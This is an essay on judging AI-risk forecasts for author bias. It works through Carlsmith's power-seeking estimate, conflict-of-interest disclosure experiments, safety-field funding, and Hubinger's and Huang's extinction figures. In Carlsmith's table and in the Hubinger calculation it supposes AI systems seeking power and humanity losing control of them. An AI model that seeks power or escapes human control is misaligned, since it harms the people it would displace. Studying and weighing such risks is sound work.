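Discounting a forecast for bias makes sense only where the author's bias could have affected it. If a forecast uses METR's time horizons, anyone can compare its numbers with METR's, regardless of the author's ties. The physicist who criticised *AI 2027* similarly worked from its model and code.

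The judgements need to be checked differently. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and called the estimate "highly-unstable". The estimate is the product of the probabilities of six statements, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The last column shows what the total would be if the statement in that row were certain.

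| Judgement | Probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts at a very high level by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
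| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The two 40% judgements could raise the total the most, so they are the best place to start if the estimate seems too low. A reader who suspects exaggeration can start with any of the six judgements, because halving any one halves the total.

Choosing how to break down a forecast is also a judgement. Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum listed ways humanity might turn out to be safe, and gave only a 1% chance that software can't threaten anyone physically. If there are six independent ways to be safe and each has a 10% chance, the probability of catastrophe is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. People tend to give middling probabilities to the items on any list, so listing the conditions required for catastrophe produces a low estimate of the risk, while listing the ways to escape it produces a high one. Trying both is an easy way to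 check whether the format largely determines the result.

### What disclosure does to authors and readers

Authors can declare their interests and leave readers to make allowances, but this can backfire. Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on such disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The guessers saw the jar from a distance, and advisers who had examined it closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about the arrangement, and about $24 if they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice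 too little, and guessed about $18 on average, compared with about $17 among those who didn't know.

The advisers probably became more biased either because they expected people to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate, or because they felt free to exaggerate after giving fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both explanations and found that it helped to show people biased and unbiased advice side by side. This is the best experimental support for looking up a second estimate. Patients seldom ask for a second opinion, partly because it takes time and money and might insult their doctor, but these reasons don't apply to readers of AI forecasts.

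Later experiments have had mixed results on how harmful disclosure is. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. However, disclosure worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain and Banker think it remains inadequate in medicine, where bias is often unintentional. AI forecasters are probably more like doctors than like the lying advisers in those experiments, so readers shouldn't expect much from their disclosures. But unlike the advisers in the coin experiment, forecasters publish under their own names and may later be scored for accuracy.

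A disclosed interest is only a reason to check the author's judgements, and readers shouldn't trust the forecast more because the author was open about it. Disclosure can still have some effect, since people do give conflicts of interest some weight. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites evidence that patients who believe doctors accept gifts from drug companies trust doctors significantly less. A disclosure rule may also persuade some people to refuse the gift.

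### Earlier statements and unwelcome findings

Most of the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment didn't notice that their side had influenced them, so statements an author made before taking a job or grant are better evidence of its influence than the author's own account. Those earlier statements need to include a numerical estimate, because an author who was already concerned about AI risk may still have thought the probability was low.

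A finding that goes against its author's interests doesn't need to be discounted for bias. SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on its methods. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has nevertheless lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. A reader can take those reductions at face value. SaferAI also consistently ranks Anthropic above every other company, and that ranking does need checking because Tallinn would presumably be pleased with it.

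### What AI risk papers disclose

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and sorted them by cause and type. They state that Coefficient Giving paid for the work but had no role in its design, data collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting. They also declare that two of the ten authors work for Harmony Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI risks, and that this did not influence the conclusions.

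Medical journals usually ask for more disclosure. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which each author lists grants, fees, shares and similar interests from the past 36 months, as well as paid or unpaid leadership roles in advocacy groups. The repository's declaration of interests doesn't mention that another author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. His affiliation is on the title page, so it isn't hidden, but a reader has to know that the institute campaigns on AI risk to recognize it as an interest.

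The statement about the funder rules out direct interference but not selection, because Coefficient Giving still chose to fund this project over others. That matters little here, since the repository doesn't estimate how likely its risks are, but it would matter more for a paper whose main result is a probability. Carlsmith disclosed that his report was part of an Open Philanthropy project and stressed that the views were his own. Forecasters could save readers much of the work of checking by also listing any shares they hold in AI companies and their earlier estimates, with dates.

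### Preregistration, red teams and independent money

Preregistration means publishing a plan for the analysis before seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large American trials of heart disease treatments before and after 2000, when registration became standard. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 showed a significant benefit, but only two of the 25 later ones did. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as better existing treatments, but it is large enough to suggest that researchers had been choosing favourable outcomes.

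Slattery and colleagues registered their plan in April 2024 and later added two rules for excluding documents. Because they reported the change, a critic can look up what the new rules removed. Forecasters could also register their definitions, data and models. Registration would do less to control bias in an estimate like Carlsmith's, because anyone choosing six probabilities can calculate the final estimate before registering them.

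The physicist's unpaid criticism of *AI 2027* led to corrections. It would also help to pay a red team (a group that tries to find faults in someone's work) to look for errors in both directions. Criticism may still leave the central judgement almost unchanged, as it did in the adversarial collaboration.

Forecasters who have to keep asking for money can also become cautious about their conclusions. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. The timing of grants could explain the drop, but an institute with such an uneven income has a reason to avoid disappointing its main donor. The founder of Coordinal Research, another safety organisation, said the field has "effectively one big funder". Government money isn't always a separate source, because the National Science Foundation's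 $10.9 million AI safety programme is a partnership with Open Philanthropy.

This pressure would be weaker if funders gave long grants and fixed the full amount in advance, or if they awarded grants through the kind of lottery that Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulation supports.

### Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%

It is worth finding a forecast's original words because news reports can misstate them. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger wrote that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade is above 10%. KEYT, a California television station, reported that he had put it under 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the post. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* correctly described the figure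 as a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement.

Hubinger has interests on both sides. He leads alignment science at Anthropic and used to work at MIRI, so a high risk makes his career and many of his colleagues' careers more important. Wennerberg also suspects that safety researchers find the idea of an apocalypse a little thrilling. Any Anthropic shares Hubinger owns would give him a reason to reassure people, unless fear is good marketing, as the hype theory holds. He posted weeks before a stock market listing that could have valued the company at $2 trillion, and Axios found some people calling the post a public relations disaster and others calling it deliberate fear marketing. Since people who follow the company closely couldn't agree on whether the post helped or hurt it, his employer's interest is a poor guide to the direction of any bias.

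Readers can check parts of the statement. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track to have one. This is an unwelcome admission for a company about to sell shares, and readers can compare it with Anthropic's published safety reports. He also said that his colleagues share his fear. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes one of them, Samuel Marks, who said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. An anonymous staff survey could test these claims. Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, which someone trying to alarm people would have little reason to say.

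The 10% itself depends on judgement. Hubinger didn't explain how he reached it, but suppose he gives a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2036, a 40% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that everyone dies as a result:

$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 12\%.$$

Even if superintelligence were certain to arrive, the total would rise only to 20%. If the chance of losing control were 10%, the total would be 3%. The last step is also worth checking, because people who expect the first two may doubt it. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better alignment, but said only that "most people could die".

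Hubinger was pessimistic before he worked at Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, a July 2020 podcast interview, he said the prospects for humanity weren't "looking great right now". He gave no probability, and thought advanced AI could be five years away or 70. Anthropic's money therefore didn't create his concern, but he was already at MIRI, which could have influenced him. MIRI first brought him in as an intern because of his skill at an unusual style of programming, so anything he wrote about AI before that internship would be more revealing.

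People with different interests give much lower estimates. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people by 2050 at 0.03%, and the median AI expert put it at 1.1%. Both forecasts allowed 14 more years than Hubinger's, but they were made before AI progress surprised almost everyone.

In the example above, the chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives is 20%. If Hubinger's ties tripled the odds of that judgement, the upper end of the range that other fields suggest, the undistorted figure is about 7.7%. The forecast for superintelligence needs no discount, because worried forecasters have not usually expected AI to improve too fast, so the total becomes

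$$0.6 \times 7.7\% \approx 4.6\%.$$

Bias of this size would raise an estimate of roughly 5% to 12%, but Hubinger's estimate and the superforecasters' differ by more than a factor of 100. A reader may reasonably conclude that Hubinger is sincere and that Anthropic has no adequate plan, but should give much less weight to Hubinger's number. Under the earlier discount formula, a warning that had an even chance of being issued regardless of the truth would raise a 1% estimate to about 1.5%.

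### Huang's estimate of 0%

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the world's most valuable company and the maker of most chips for advanced AI. In September 2026 he told CBS News that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Huang's claim only goes to 2030, while Hubinger's goes to 2036, so they contradict each other less than they appear to in the headlines.

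Huang's main interest is his stake in Nvidia, whose value has risen with the demand for AI. A pause in development would cut that demand. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* describes him as Nvidia's co-founder, so he has had a stake in the company from the start. This makes it harder than with Hubinger to find statements he made before he had the interest. The best substitute would be something he said about AI risk before AI became Nvidia's main business.

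Huang also made claims that people can check. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the doomers' track record is "literally horrible". That is a fair description of the best-known predictions of harm, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's about nanotechnology, but it is wrong about recent forecasts of AI capabilities, which have mostly underestimated progress. Huang also said that the AI companies aren't asking for more laws and want relief from existing ones. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 is a clear counterexample. He accused people who warn about AI of "ulterior reasons" and then said he didn't know what their motives were.

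Huang's 0% is a judgement, so his objection that Hinton's 10% is "not grounded on science" applies equally to it. Taken literally, 0% is also a far stronger claim than Hubinger's, because no evidence could change the mind of someone who starts at exactly zero. If Huang means something like 0.1%, applying the same threefold adjustment upward gives 0.3%.

Huang called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said that companies should not go "faster than we should". These concessions deserve more weight than his reassurance because they go against his interest as a chip seller.

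Readers don't need to rely on Huang for a forecast about 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of the probability of near-extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts. Those forecasts may be too low, but neither group had Huang's financial interest in selling chips.
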